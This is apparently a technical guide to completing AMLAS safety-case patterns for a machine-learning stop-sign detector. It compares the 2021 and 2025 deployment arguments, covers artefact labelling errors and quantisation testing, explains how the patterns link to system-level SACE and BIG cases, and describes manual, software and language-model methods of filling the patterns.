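The assumptions log covers the computer that will run the model, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive. The test plan sets out the tests, their expected outcomes and the reasons for considering them sufficient.

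| Subject | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from the assumed platform | No claim | G6.2, with [FF] |
| Integration test results | G6.4, with [FF] | G6.6, with [HH] |
| Adequacy of the tests | J6.1 for the scenarios, G6.5 for simulation | G6.5, with [GG] |
| Assumptions violated in operation | G6.8 and G6.9 | G6.4 |
| Wrong inputs and outputs | G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9, with [DD] as context | No claim |
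| Performance in service | G6.7 | Monitoring in S6.1, but no separate claim |

Claims G6.2 to G6.6 all have new meanings, and so do five artefact letters.

| Letter | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| [EE] | Operating scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
| [FF] | Integration test results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Blank deployment pattern | Integration test plan |
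| [HH] | Completed deployment argument | Integration test results |
| [II] | Not used | Blank deployment pattern |
| [JJ] | Not used | Completed deployment argument |

Both sets of letters are in use. AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues published in July 2025, uses the 2021 letters, although the revised AMLAS paper is dated a month earlier. The University of York's tool for building AMLAS safety cases dates from May 2022, before the revision. A developer who mixes the versions could put a list of expected errors where the 2025 pattern needs a list of assumptions, because both are labelled [DD].

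The originals also contain mistakes. In the 2025 diagram, the hardware specification in C6.4 has the label [DD] instead of [EE]. The 2021 instructions for completing the deployment argument list the artefacts of the verification stage. A developer should therefore write each artefact's name and the AMLAS version beside its letter.

### What the revision gains and loses

The main gain in the 2025 version is G6.2, a claim specifically about the platform. Hawkins and colleagues had already told developers to check their assumptions about the target hardware, but no such claim depended on the result. Now a developer who skips the check has nothing to put in [FF], and the gap is visible. The assumptions log also makes updates easier to argue about. If a supplier releases a new version of a software library, the team can compare it with the log to show that it is compatible with the old one.

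The revision drops the operating scenarios and the claim about simulation. Integration tests in the 2025 version check mainly that the platform does not impair the model's performance, so a team could run them on stored images without driving the car. This is consistent with Paterson and colleagues' decision to leave system-level testing outside AMLAS. But a team that uses a simulator for its integration tests should restore the 2021 claim that the simulator is representative, because nothing in the 2025 diagram replaces it.

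G6.4 is the weakest of the three new claims. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the assumptions log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. Engineers can use the log to identify which assumptions to monitor, but not to show that it lists all of them. An independent review of the log against the system and environment descriptions would be better evidence.

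The claim is also narrower than the accompanying text, which includes "offline" monitoring for changes that make the safety requirements themselves unsuitable. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) provides the example. It examines a system that regulators had already approved and looks for new hazards in the way a UK hospital used it alongside its other tools. The system labels biopsy images as benign or suspicious and produces a map that fades out tissue it classifies as unsuspicious.

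Paterson and colleagues mention a hazard that emerged in deployment, in which the system correctly identifies cancer but its map marks too little of the tissue. A pathologist who relied on the map could overlook part of the tumour. The hospital's computers could match the specification exactly, and the classification would be correct, so neither G6.2 nor a test of classification accuracy would reveal the problem. The discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis, on which the Stage 1 requirements depend. A developer could cover such cases by extending G6.4 to "any violated deployment assumptions and any newly identified hazards".

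### Restoring the claim about wrong outputs

The detector can be wrong while every deployment assumption holds. SR1 allows it to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames, even on the right hardware and in the expected weather. G6.4 does not apply to these errors because they violate no assumption. Paterson and colleagues write that the wider system needs ways to recover if monitoring shows that the component is not meeting its requirements, for example by switching to another component, but the 2025 diagram includes no claim that the system can recover.

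One defence of the omission is that engineers derived SR1 from the decision component's rules, so the requirement already allows for some missed frames. This is reasonable, but it relies on assumption A1.1, which the safety case for the whole car has to support.

York's guidance for whole systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), has a suitable place for the argument under its claim that potential hazardous failures at each level of the design are acceptably managed. If the car's safety case supports this claim for errors by the detector, the deployment argument can refer to it with an away goal. SACE does not cover safety activities after deployment, so the evidence for G6.4 has to come from elsewhere.

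A developer without such a system-level argument should add a fourth claim under S6.1, such as "The car satisfies its safety requirements despite the detector errors listed in the erroneous behaviour log". The 2021 claims about monitoring and response would sit beneath it, along with the justification that the list of errors is sufficient. The log needs a new label, and [KK] is the first that the 2025 version does not use. The entries for the stop-sign detector could include the following.

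| Error | How the car could notice | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign disappears for a few frames | The object database still contains the sign | Keep the sign in the database and continue braking | Tests that delete detections for runs of different lengths |
| A false sign appears in one frame | Neighbouring frames do not contain it | Wait for more detections before braking | Tests that insert false boxes |
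| The detector misses a sign in every frame | A map shows a stop sign at the junction | Stop as the map indicates | Tests that remove every detection of a sign |

The last error, a missed sign, is the hardest to handle because the detector's output is the same as on a road without a sign. Without a map or another source of information, the car cannot detect the error, and the monitoring claim is false for missed signs. The developer would then have to argue that such misses are rare enough to accept. Engineers can run all three kinds of test without waiting for the detector to fail, by altering its output before it reaches the object database.

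### The stop-sign detector on TensorFlow Lite

Paterson and colleagues instantiate the 2025 pattern using an example in which the software changes. The team develops the detector in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices. The car's computer is the one named in the assumptions log, so only the software differs. A compiler prepares the model for TensorFlow Lite by quantising its weights (storing them at lower precision).

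A common method replaces each 32-bit weight w with an 8-bit integer q and a scale s that many weights share:

w ≈ s × q, where s = max|w| / 127

If the largest weight in a group is 1.27, s is 0.01. A weight of 0.0537 becomes 0.05, and a weight of 0.004 becomes zero. Each error is small, but a network combines millions of weights, so the team cannot predict the effect on the boxes from the rounding alone.

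Published results show why the team has to measure the effect. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a network that identifies 20 types of tree from photographs of bark. Its accuracy stayed at 95.91% after conversion to TensorFlow Lite at full precision, but fell to 84.46% and 84.27% with two forms of quantisation. In *Deep Learning for Real Time Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022), conversion before quantisation also had little effect on a network that locates satellites in images, reducing the mean overlap between its predicted boxes and the true ones from 0.9426 to 0.9408.

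Averages can also hide changes in individual results, so *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) measures how often original and quantised models disagree, as well as how accurate they are. A quantised stop-sign detector could find 20 signs in clear weather that the original missed, and miss 20 in fog that the original found. Its overall recall would be the same, but it would be more dangerous in fog. The team should compare the two versions image by image and report the results for each condition.

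The completed pattern could contain the following entries. The change of library, the matching hardware and the rerun of verification come from Paterson and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative.

| Element | Content for the detector |
|---|---|
| Assumptions log [DD] | The computer, TensorFlow with 32-bit weights, the camera, 30 frames per second and the expected road conditions |
| Platform specification [EE] | The same computer, with TensorFlow Lite and 8-bit weights |
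| Validation report [FF] | The computer matches, but the library and the precision of the weights differ |
| Test plan [GG] | Repeat verification on the car's computer, with pass limits taken from SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| Test results [HH] | Missed signs, false detections, position errors and processing time |
| Support for G6.4 | A procedure that requires the team to repeat the tests in [GG] before it changes the library or camera |

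Here, G6.2 needs the test results in [HH] as well as [FF]. [FF] can record that the weights are less precise, but only the test results can show that the lower precision is harmless. The 2025 pattern places [HH] under G6.6, in a different branch, so the developer should also cite it under G6.2. Reviewers should then not count the two branches as independent support for G6.1, because one faulty test would weaken both.

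Repeating the original verification tests is also not quite enough, because they measure mean average precision. Suppose the original detector finds the sign in 960 of 1,000 frames at the confidence threshold the car uses, and quantisation lowers every confidence score by 0.02. If 30 of those detections were less than 0.02 above the threshold, the car now finds the sign in only 930 frames, which violates SR1. Average precision does not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The team therefore has to measure missed signs and false detections at the car's threshold, or choose a new threshold and test that.

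Tests on stored images can also miss the problem of a slow computer. If the computer takes 50 milliseconds per frame, it can process only 20 of the 30 frames that arrive each second. Even a detector that never missed a sign in the frames it processed would find it in only 67% of the camera's frames. Hawkins and colleagues give worst-case running time as an example of what to check in integration tests. The team should play the recordings at normal speed and count every skipped frame as a miss.

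Any formal proofs from the verification stage apply to the network with its original weights. The team would have to repeat them on the quantised network or remove them from the argument for the deployed detector.

If the quantised detector fails, the developers may try other settings, such as keeping some layers at full precision. They should compare these settings on the internal test data and return to the verification data only with their final choice, so that verification remains independent.

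## How the six arguments join into one safety case

The six AMLAS patterns form a single argument with the scoping claim, G1.1, at the top. Most of them support a claim in that argument, and the claim loses its basis if they fail. The data and learning arguments instead attach at assurance claim points, and the effect of their failure is less obvious. The whole argument about the detector becomes one part of the car's safety case.

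### The connections between the patterns

Strategy S1.1 leads to the top claims of the requirements pattern (G2.1) and the deployment pattern (G6.1). Under G2.1, claims G2.4 and G2.5 each lead to one verification argument for every requirement of their type. The learning and data arguments attach to C2.2 and C2.3, the contexts of G2.2. (In one sentence of the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues call both of these the data argument pattern. [W] is the learning pattern and [R] is the data pattern.)

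The outline for the stop-sign detector, using the 2025 patterns, is as follows.

- **G1.1:** The object detection component satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 in the defined environment. The contexts are [B], [C], [D] and [E], and the assumption is A1.1.
  - **S1.1:** Argue over development and deployment.
    - **G2.1:** The development of the model satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.
      - **S2.1:** Argue over the ML safety requirements, MLR1 and MLR2.
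        - **G2.3:** MLR1 and MLR2 preserve the intent of SR1, SR2 and SR3.
        - **G2.2:** The model satisfies MLR1 and MLR2.
          - **C2.2, the model [V]:** An assurance claim point leads to G4.1, that the development of the model is sufficient.
          - **C2.3, the data [N], [O] and [P]:** An assurance claim point leads to G3.1, that the data are sufficient.
          - **S2.2:** Argue over types of requirement.
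            - **G2.4, performance:** Verification argument, copy 1. G5.1 is that the model satisfies MLR1.
            - **G2.5, robustness:** Verification argument, copy 2. G5.1 is that the model satisfies MLR2.
    - **G6.1:** The deployed component satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

The outline grows to 43 claims when it includes the inner claims of every pattern and both testing and formal proof in each verification argument. Each copy of the verification argument contains nine of these claims. If the developer split MLR2 into one requirement for each of its 21 settings, the outline would have 22 copies of the verification argument and 223 claims.

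The Safety-Critical Systems Club requires identifiers to be unique within a module, which is a self-contained part of an argument. The developer should therefore put each verification argument in its own module or rename its claims, for example as G5.1-MLR1 and G5.1-MLR2. The two arguments are also not fully independent, because they concern the same model and probably use the same test platform and images. If the developers had seen those images, both arguments would be weaker.

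The diagram omits two dependencies between development and deployment. One is that G6.1 depends on G2.1. The claims under G6.1 are mainly that the new platform and later changes do no harm, which is enough to support G6.1 only if the model already satisfied the allocated requirements, as G2.1 claims. A reviewer should therefore not treat the two branches as independent reasons to believe G1.1.

The 2025 deployment pattern also omits the model itself, [V], from its contexts, so a team could fill in every blank in the pattern and still install a different trained detector from the one it verified. The developer could add [V] as a context of G6.1 and record a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file, in every set of test results. Matching checksums would show that all the tests used the same model.

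### What an assurance claim point does

An assurance claim point marks a place where the main argument relies on something it does not defend. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes the safety argument, which gives the reasons the system is safe, from the confidence argument, which gives the reasons to trust the evidence, context and reasoning in the safety argument. Engineers had been mixing the two in one diagram. These mixed diagrams were long and hard to review, and their weaknesses were easy to overlook.

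In the detector's safety argument, the model's score on the verification images is the evidence that it satisfies MLR1. The confidence arguments give reasons to trust those images and the process that produced the model.

The assurance claim points under G2.2 are on links to contexts. The author has to show that the context material is appropriate (right for this use) and trustworthy (free from flaws). The 2011 paper gives the example of an insulin pump whose safety argument refers to a design document. The document would not be trustworthy if the word processor had corrupted it or the author had cited the wrong version. It would not be appropriate if a patient had altered the pump, because it would no longer describe the device in use.

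A full confidence argument contains reasons to believe the assertion, a list of the remaining gaps in knowledge, and reasons why those gaps are acceptable. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues call the gaps "assurance deficits". A gap may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument barely depends on it. For example, a corrupted design document matters less if engineers also test the pump as built.

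The AMLAS data and learning patterns mostly cover the first of these parts. The data pattern has no claim that developers have identified the remaining gaps and shown them to be acceptable, so developers could omit this explanation without leaving any claim visibly unsupported. Adding a claim under G3.1, such as "The remaining gaps in the data do not undermine G2.2", would fix this.

### If the data argument fails but the tests pass

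Suppose reviewers reject G3.1, the claim that the data are sufficient, even though the detector has passed every verification test. G2.2 is still fully supported in the diagram, because the data argument is attached only to a context. Whether reviewers should still accept G2.2 depends on which data were insufficient.

| Fault | What the passed tests are worth |
|---|---|
| The development data have too few images of heavy rain, but the verification data have enough | The tests remain good evidence, because they measure the finished model in heavy rain |
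| The verification data contain near-duplicates of the development images | The tests say little about new signs |
| The same staff drew boxes that were too large in all three data sets | The detector may pass because it has learned the error that the tests contain |

G2.2 could be true in all three cases, but the tests give much reason to believe it only in the first. C2.3 combines all three data sets, so a reviewer who sees only that its confidence argument has failed cannot tell which case applies. The developer should replace C2.3 with three contexts, each with its own assurance claim point.

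In the 2025 version, inadequate verification images also make G5.9 false, so the testing claim above it visibly loses support. In the 2021 version, they would affect only the confidence argument.

A simple calculation shows how much a doubt about the verification data can matter. (It is original and does not come from AMLAS.) A detector that misses 5% of signs has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 59 signs without a miss. Let t be the probability that the verification data are sound, and assume that flawed data would always let the detector pass. Its chance of passing is then

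P(pass) = 0.05t + (1 − t)

If t is 0.9, the chance is 14.5%, almost three times what it is with sound data. Adding more signs of the same kind reduces only the first term, so the chance cannot fall below 10%. Beyond a certain point, checking the labels and the separation of the data sets is worth more than running more tests.

An assurance claim point represents the role of development data reasonably well, because good data are neither necessary nor sufficient for G2.2. A model can satisfy its requirements despite poor training data or violate them despite good data. One could object that development data belong in the main argument, since the 2011 paper reserves the safety argument for matters with a direct causal role in controlling hazards, and a shortage of rainy images can cause a detector to miss signs in the rain. Keeping the data out of the main argument also carries a risk that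 readers will treat the confidence argument as optional, because the main diagram looks complete without it.

A failed data argument needs a response, and Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list four: change the design, restrict how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument. If the verification data include too few images of heavy rain, the car's engineers could add a map of stop signs or forbid automated driving in heavy rain. The detector's team could instead run a separate track test with artificial rain or collect more of those images.

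### The component's place in the system case

Paterson and colleagues write that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as York's SACE. In the first version of SACE (2022), Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which sets out the requirements and limits that keep the risk from those scenarios acceptable. They then divide these requirements among successively smaller parts of the design, in levels called tiers.

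In one SACE example, tier 0 is a self-driving car, and tier 1 contains its sensing, control and actuation systems. Control includes perception, and perception includes detection, so the stop-sign detector would be at tier 3. The SACE pattern has a separate claim for each safety requirement at each tier, so G1.1 would support three system-level claims, one each for SR1, SR2 and SR3. If the detector violated only SR3, G1.1 would be false and all three claims would lose their support. If G1.1 were divided into one claim per requirement, only the SR3 claim would lose its support.

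#### Discharging A1.1

The car's safety case has to turn A1.1, the assumption about the allocated requirements, into a supported claim. Stage 4 of SACE provides most of the material for this. Its top claim is that engineers have adequately allocated, decomposed and interpreted each tier's requirements at the next tier down. For each higher-tier requirement, the pattern has a supporting claim that the lower-tier requirements adequately capture it. The evidence is a justification report.

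Hawkins and colleagues want this report to explain why the lower requirements are sufficient, not just list which requirement comes from which. For the detector, the report would contain the calculation behind the 95% and 80 metres in SR1.

Even a good report would justify only part of A1.1. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, the engineers could still pass the incomplete requirements accurately from tier to tier. The car's safety case therefore also needs SACE's arguments that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete and that the safe operating concept deals with each one.

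There may also be a gap between SACE and AMLAS. SACE's stated scope includes requirements for subsystems but not for individual components. In AMLAS, developers record the component's requirements in [E] but only assume that they are right. Other passages in SACE include components among the tiers, so engineers can apply the Stage 4 pattern once more, between perception and the detector. If a car maker follows SACE and a supplier follows AMLAS, they should agree in writing who will do this.

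#### Linking the two cases with modules

The developer can draw these links with GSN modules, one for the car and one for the detector. Separate modules also prevent a clash of labels, because G4.1 is a claim about model development in AMLAS and a claim about requirements in SACE. The detector's module makes G1.1 public together with its contexts and assumptions, and the car's module refers to G1.1 with an away goal. GSN also allows an away goal to be attached to a claim as context, so the developer could replace A1.1 with an away goal for the system-level claim about the detector's requirements.

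Each module would then depend on the other, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club permits as long as the argument is not circular. To avoid circularity here, the engineers must derive SR1 to SR3 from the car's hazards and design. If they set SR1 at 95% because the detector had scored 95% in testing, the requirement and the test result would justify each other.

An author who supports a claim with an away goal also asserts that the contexts of the two claims are consistent. Suppose the car's safety case covers driving at night, but [B], the operating environment description in the detector's safety case, covers only daylight. G1.1 might be true as written, but it would not support the claim about the car.

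#### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts an ethics argument at the top of the safety case. One or more system safety arguments support it, and arguments about particular AI models support those. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The system argument is based on SACE, and the argument for a model with a specific purpose is based on AMLAS. The AMLAS scoping argument connects the two by relating the model's role to the system's hazardous scenarios.

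The ethics argument includes a claim that no group bears the risks of a system without receiving any of the benefits. This could matter for SR2, because drivers behind the car may be hurt if it brakes for a sign that does not exist, although they gain little from the automation. Choosing between more missed signs and more false detections is therefore partly a choice about who bears the risk, which test results alone cannot settle.

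The BIG paper changes "ML component" to "ML Model" in G1.1 and renumbers the claim G3.1, which is the number AMLAS uses for its top data claim. The change of wording matters because a model cannot guarantee some requirements alone. In the paper's example of a satellite that detects wildfires, one requirement is to inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, but the delay also depends on when the satellite passes over the fire and how the alert reaches the ground. Developers should therefore keep the AMLAS wording, and the system engineers should check J2.1 for requirements of this kind.

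### Following a new camera through the structure

Suppose the supplier stops making the car's camera, and engineers choose a replacement with the same resolution but a wider field of view. Under both versions of AMLAS, developers should repeat the deployment stage when they update the component, which here is the detector. The new camera changes the system around the detector but not the detector itself, so the detector's developers may learn of the change only through [C], the system description.

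The change could easily be unsafe. If the old camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away appears 1,000 × 0.75 / 80 ≈ 9.4 pixels wide. If the new camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, the same sign appears 6.6 pixels wide and reaches 9.4 pixels only when the car is 56 metres away. A detector that needs signs to be about nine pixels wide would then violate SR1, even though part of the evidence for DR1, that the cameras have identical resolution, would still be true.

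The new camera may also affect the allocated requirements, because engineers used the frame rate to derive them. At 60 frames per second instead of 30, SR2 would allow about 36 false detections a minute instead of 18. Hawkins and colleagues use bought-in parts such as sensors to explain why engineers may have to redefine safety requirements late in a project. If such a part cannot meet its original requirements, engineers may need to add other components and allocate the requirements again. The review therefore has to start with the car's safety case, before anyone retests the detector.

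[C] is a context of G1.1, so it applies to everything beneath that claim. Formally, the new camera means the team has to review the whole argument again, but they can use the artefacts to draw up a more useful list of what to review.

| Part of the case | What to reopen | What the team has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System case | The claim that replaces A1.1, and [E] | SR1 to SR3 suit the new view and frame rate |
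| Scoping | C1.2 and, if the input format changes, C1.3 | [C] and [D] describe the new camera and its output |
| Requirements | G2.3, J2.1 and [J] | The conversion from boxes to distances is still correct, and the table of conditions includes effects such as lens flare |
| Data | G3.4, [Q] and [S], plus G3.2 and G3.5 if the data requirements change | The existing images represent those from the new camera |
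| Learning | G4.2 and [X] | The existing model passes internal tests on images from the new camera |
| Verification, both copies | G5.3, G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9, plus G5.4, G5.7 and G5.8 if there are proofs | The tests and proofs apply to the new images |
| Deployment | G6.2 to G6.6, with [DD] to [HH] | The assumptions, tests and monitoring match the new camera |

Some claims do not need to be reopened if the team keeps the existing model. The labels on the old images are as accurate as before, and the record of why the developers chose YOLO has not changed. The claim that verification was independent also holds, as long as the developers do not see any new verification images.

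A sensible early test is to mount both cameras on one car, drive it past the same signs and run the detector on both recordings. If missed signs, false detections and position errors are similar in every condition, the comparison is good evidence for G3.4 and helps show that the old test results still apply. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify in the data generation log any data from a system that is close to the intended one but not identical, so the comparison results belong there.

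If the results differ, the developers will probably have to retrain the detector. Retraining replaces [V], the context of G2.2, and requires them to review the rest of the learning argument. The deployment argument and both copies of the verification argument then need new results. If the developers have studied the verification images on which the old model failed, they have also lost the independence claimed in G5.2 and need new images. Until they re-establish G1.1, the car's safety case has no support from the detector for driving with the new camera.

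## How a developer fills a pattern, by hand and by software

A developer completes each AMLAS pattern at the end of its stage, so the team may fill in the detector's six patterns months apart, using documents by several people. Hawkins and colleagues list the artefacts that go into each pattern but do not break the work into steps. In practice, the work consists of seven operations.

### Seven operations

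1. Replace every placeholder with a particular artefact and its version. A reference to "the test results" becomes ambiguous as soon as the team retrains the detector and tests it again.
2. Repeat branches. The detector's ML safety requirements, [H], are MLR1 and MLR2, so it needs two verification arguments.
3. Choose branches. In each verification argument, the developer keeps testing, formal proof or both, and deletes anything left over.
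4. Write the justifications. The 2021 patterns have eight, and none has an artefact letter, so the developer has to compose the text.
5. Develop unfinished claims, such as G5.6 on the test platform, or leave the hollow diamond in place to show the gap.
6. Add or remove claims and record the reason. A team that never uses a simulator can delete G6.5, for example, because that claim is about simulations.
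7. Check that every diagram uses the same version of each shared artefact.

The table shows one element of each GSN type before and after these operations. The system report comes from the 2025 paper, and the other document names are invented.

| Element | In the pattern (abridged) | Completed for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1.1 | {ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment | The object detection component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment |
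| Strategy S2.2 | Argue over the types of ML safety requirement | Argue over performance (MLR1) and robustness (MLR2), as no other type affects safety here |
| Context C1.2 | {System description} [C] | System and architecture report 2.04 |
| Assumption A1.1 | The system safety process has identified the allocated requirements | Hazard analysis 12, issue 4, has correctly identified SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
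| Justification J5.1 | {Reasons for the combination of verification methods} | Testing alone is used for MLR1 because current proof tools cannot handle the full detector |
| Solution under G5.5 | {Verification results} [Z] | Verification report 7, issue 2, for detector 1.4 |

The last operation is easy to overlook. Suppose reviewers decide that the score of 0.90 in MLR1 is too low, and the team raises it to 0.92 in issue 4 of [H]. Context C2.1 now refers to issue 4, but the existing test reports use the threshold from issue 3. If the detector scored 0.91, it met the old requirement but not the new one, yet its test report still appears in the diagram as support.

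### Where each artefact goes

The 2021 guidance has 34 lettered artefacts, from [A] to [HH]. Six are blank patterns ([F], [I], [R], [W], [BB] and [GG]) and six are completed arguments ([G], [K], [T], [Y], [CC] and [HH]). The other 22 are the material that fills the patterns.

| Artefact | Place in the 2021 argument |
|---|---|
| [A] System safety requirements | None directly, but [E] comes from them |
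| [B] Operating environment | Context C1.1 of G1.1 |
| [C] System description | Context C1.2 of G1.1 |
| [D] ML component description | Context C1.3 of G1.1 |
| [E] Allocated safety requirements | Context C1.4 of G1.1, and the requirements in G2.1 and G6.1 |
| [H] ML safety requirements | Context C2.1 of S2.1, and the requirements in G2.4, G2.5 and each G5.1 |
| [J] Requirements validation results | Solution under G2.3 |
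| [L] Data requirements | Context of S3.1 |
| [M] Data requirements justification report | Solution under G3.2 |
| [N] Development data | Context of G2.2 and G3.1 |
| [O] Internal test data | Context of G2.2 and G3.1, and the data for the tests in G4.2 |
| [P] Verification data | Context of G2.2 and G3.1, and the data for the tests in G5.3 |
| [Q] Data generation log | Context of G3.3 |
| [S] Data validation results | Solutions under G3.4 to G3.7 |
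| [U] Model development log | Solutions under G4.5 to G4.7 |
| [V] ML model | Context of G2.2 and G4.1 |
| [X] Internal test results | Solution under G4.2 |
| [Z] Verification results | Solutions under G5.5 and G5.7 |
| [AA] Verification log | Evidence for G5.2 |
| [DD] Erroneous behaviour log | Context of G6.6 |
| [EE] Operating scenarios | Context of G6.2 |
| [FF] Integration test results | Evidence for G6.4 (labelled C6.2) |

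Assumption A1.1 connects the system safety requirements, [A], to the rest of the argument. Citing [A] in the completed text of A1.1 would let a reviewer trace SR1, SR2 and SR3 back to the requirements for the whole car.

None of the 22 artefacts is evidence for G5.6, G5.8, G6.5, G6.7, G6.8 or G6.9. A developer who works through the letters in order will therefore reach [HH] with these six claims unsupported. The evidence for them needs new labels, such as [Z1] for a comparison between the test platform and the car.

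### Labelling errors in the published patterns

Both versions contain errors that a developer could copy into a safety case.

| Place | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Activity 11 | [H] for the internal test data and [M] for the selected model | [O] and [V] |
| 2021, Activity 16 | (W) for the integration test results | [FF] |
| 2021, Activity 17 | Pattern [BB], inputs [AA], [Z] and [P], and output [CC] | Pattern [GG], inputs [DD], [EE] and [FF], and output [HH] |
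| 2021, text on G2.2 | "ML Data Argument Pattern" for both [W] and [R] | [W] is the learning pattern |
| 2021, cross-references | Activity 4 for data requirements, 5 for creating the model and 6 for verification | Activities 6, 10 and 13 |
| 2025, data diagram | G2.2, G2.3 and J2.2 | G3.2, G3.3 and J3.1 |
| 2025, deployment diagram | [DD] for the platform specification | [EE] |

A person who reads the surrounding text will notice most of these wrong labels. They matter more when software matches files to elements by label, because nearly all of them are the correct labels for something else. A script that followed Activity 11 literally would load the safety requirements as test data. With the 2025 data diagram, a program could confuse the claim that the data requirements are sufficient with the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements, because both are labelled G2.2. The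 developer should correct the labels before giving the patterns to any program.

### York's tool for Microsoft Visio

The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) describes an add-in for Visio, Microsoft's diagram editor. It follows version 1.1 of the guidance, so it does not include the 2025 patterns.

The user double-clicks an artefact and either edits its description or attaches a file. The tool copies the entry into every argument that refers to the artefact, which removes much of the risk that two diagrams will cite different versions. It also deletes the curly brackets, hides the triangle under the affected elements and gives the artefact a dark green border. Justifications, assumptions, some goals and one context have no associated artefact, so the user has to edit their text directly.

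To repeat branches, the user enters the number of performance and robustness requirements. For two performance requirements and three robustness requirements, the tool prepares five sets of verification results, each with its own tab for files and notes. The user can click the solid diamond in the verification pattern to remove either the testing branch or the formal branch. A tracker shows which artefacts are complete, which later activities use them and what percentage of the work is finished.

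On its page *The AMLAS Tool*, the university says that users can "automatically create a safety case" as they work through the method. The tool automates only the copying and drawing. It treats an artefact as instantiated once a user makes any change to its text or adds any file path, so replacing "{System Safety Requirements}" with "to be written" advances the progress bar. A bar at 100% therefore means someone has edited every blank, but the evidence may still be missing or out of date.

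The tool's designers also limited the sixth operation by restricting how far users can extend or change the arguments. For instance, a team that wanted to add the model [V] as a context of G6.1 would have to do so outside the tool or risk damaging the document. The tool exports only a Visio report on the artefacts, but fuller export to Word and Excel is planned for a later release.

### Patterns with an exact meaning

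A program can check a finished argument against a pattern only if the pattern is precisely defined. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who developed safety case software at NASA's Ames Research Center, found that most GSN tools lacked such definitions. In *Tool support for assurance case development* (2018), they attribute this partly to the informality of the notation and describe developers filling patterns by copying and pasting.

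Denney and Pai (2013) define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all the concrete arguments that a developer can produce from it. If ⟦P⟧ is that set for pattern P, an argument D follows the pattern exactly when

D ∈ ⟦P⟧

In the verification pattern, for example, the fork has two branches and requires at least one, so each requirement has 2² − 1 = 3 permitted shapes: testing alone, proof alone or both. The detector has two requirements, which gives 3² = 9 permitted combinations. None of them leaves MLR2 without support, so a program can reject a diagram that does, without any information about stop signs.

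Denney and Pai also clarify when a pattern may use multiplicity, the symbol for repeating a branch, and when it may refer to itself. A pattern that divides a requirement into smaller requirements could apply again to each of those, but the repetition has to end. They call this condition well-founded recursion.

Their method takes the pattern and a structured set of data as input, and an algorithm generates the argument. It grew out of earlier work on producing parts of arguments from tables of requirements. For the detector, the input might look like this (the report names are again invented):

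| Requirement | Type | Test results | Formal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR1 | Performance | Report 7, section 2 | None |
| MLR2 | Robustness | Report 7, section 3 | Proof report 2 |

The program would create one verification argument per row and leave the formal branch out of the first argument. To add MLR3, the team would add a row and run the program again. In a 2015 NASA memorandum, Denney and Pai describe how their software, AdvoCATE, can fill patterns automatically in this way, or interactively. They also add six new patterns.

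In *Weaving an assurance case from design* (2015), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues proposed taking the data directly from the engineers' models of the system. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025) explains that such methods combine a pattern with a system model and extract the information the argument needs. A developer would specify once that {ML component} corresponds to a particular block in the car's architecture model. If engineers renamed the block, the program could update the name throughout the safety case.

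Automatic updates can leave old evidence under new claims. Suppose the team replaces detector 1.4 with 1.5, and the program updates [V] everywhere. The test reports still cover version 1.4, but they now appear under claims about version 1.5. The data therefore need to include the model version that each report covers, so that the program can flag the mismatch.

How much a program can check depends on what the developer has recorded.

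| Error in the detector's safety case | Can a program find it? |
|---|---|
| A claim still contains curly brackets | Yes |
| [H] has two requirements, but there is only one verification argument | Yes |
| Two claims have the same identifier | Yes |
| A claim supports itself through a loop | Yes |
| The test report covers an older detector | Yes, if both entries include a version |
| No ML safety requirement covers SR3 | Yes, if the developer has recorded which requirement covers which |
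| MLR1 does not guarantee SR1 | Only if someone first translates both requirements into logic |
| J5.1 gives a poor reason for omitting formal proof | No |
| The hazard analysis overlooked temporary stop signs | No |

The errors in the last three rows are the most likely to make the car unsafe, and an argument that contains them can still follow its pattern exactly.

### Language models that fill patterns

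Denney and Pai's methods need structured data, but most of a developer's material is in reports, spreadsheets and notes. Large language models can read such material directly. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They rewrote each pattern as predicates, which are short logical statements about its elements and links, and asked the models to produce a completed case. They ran nine experiments, with five runs each.

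The models sometimes repeated branches the wrong number of times or left pattern symbols in the finished argument. An ordinary program can detect both errors, so a developer could check the output's structure with one and send back any faulty argument for correction.

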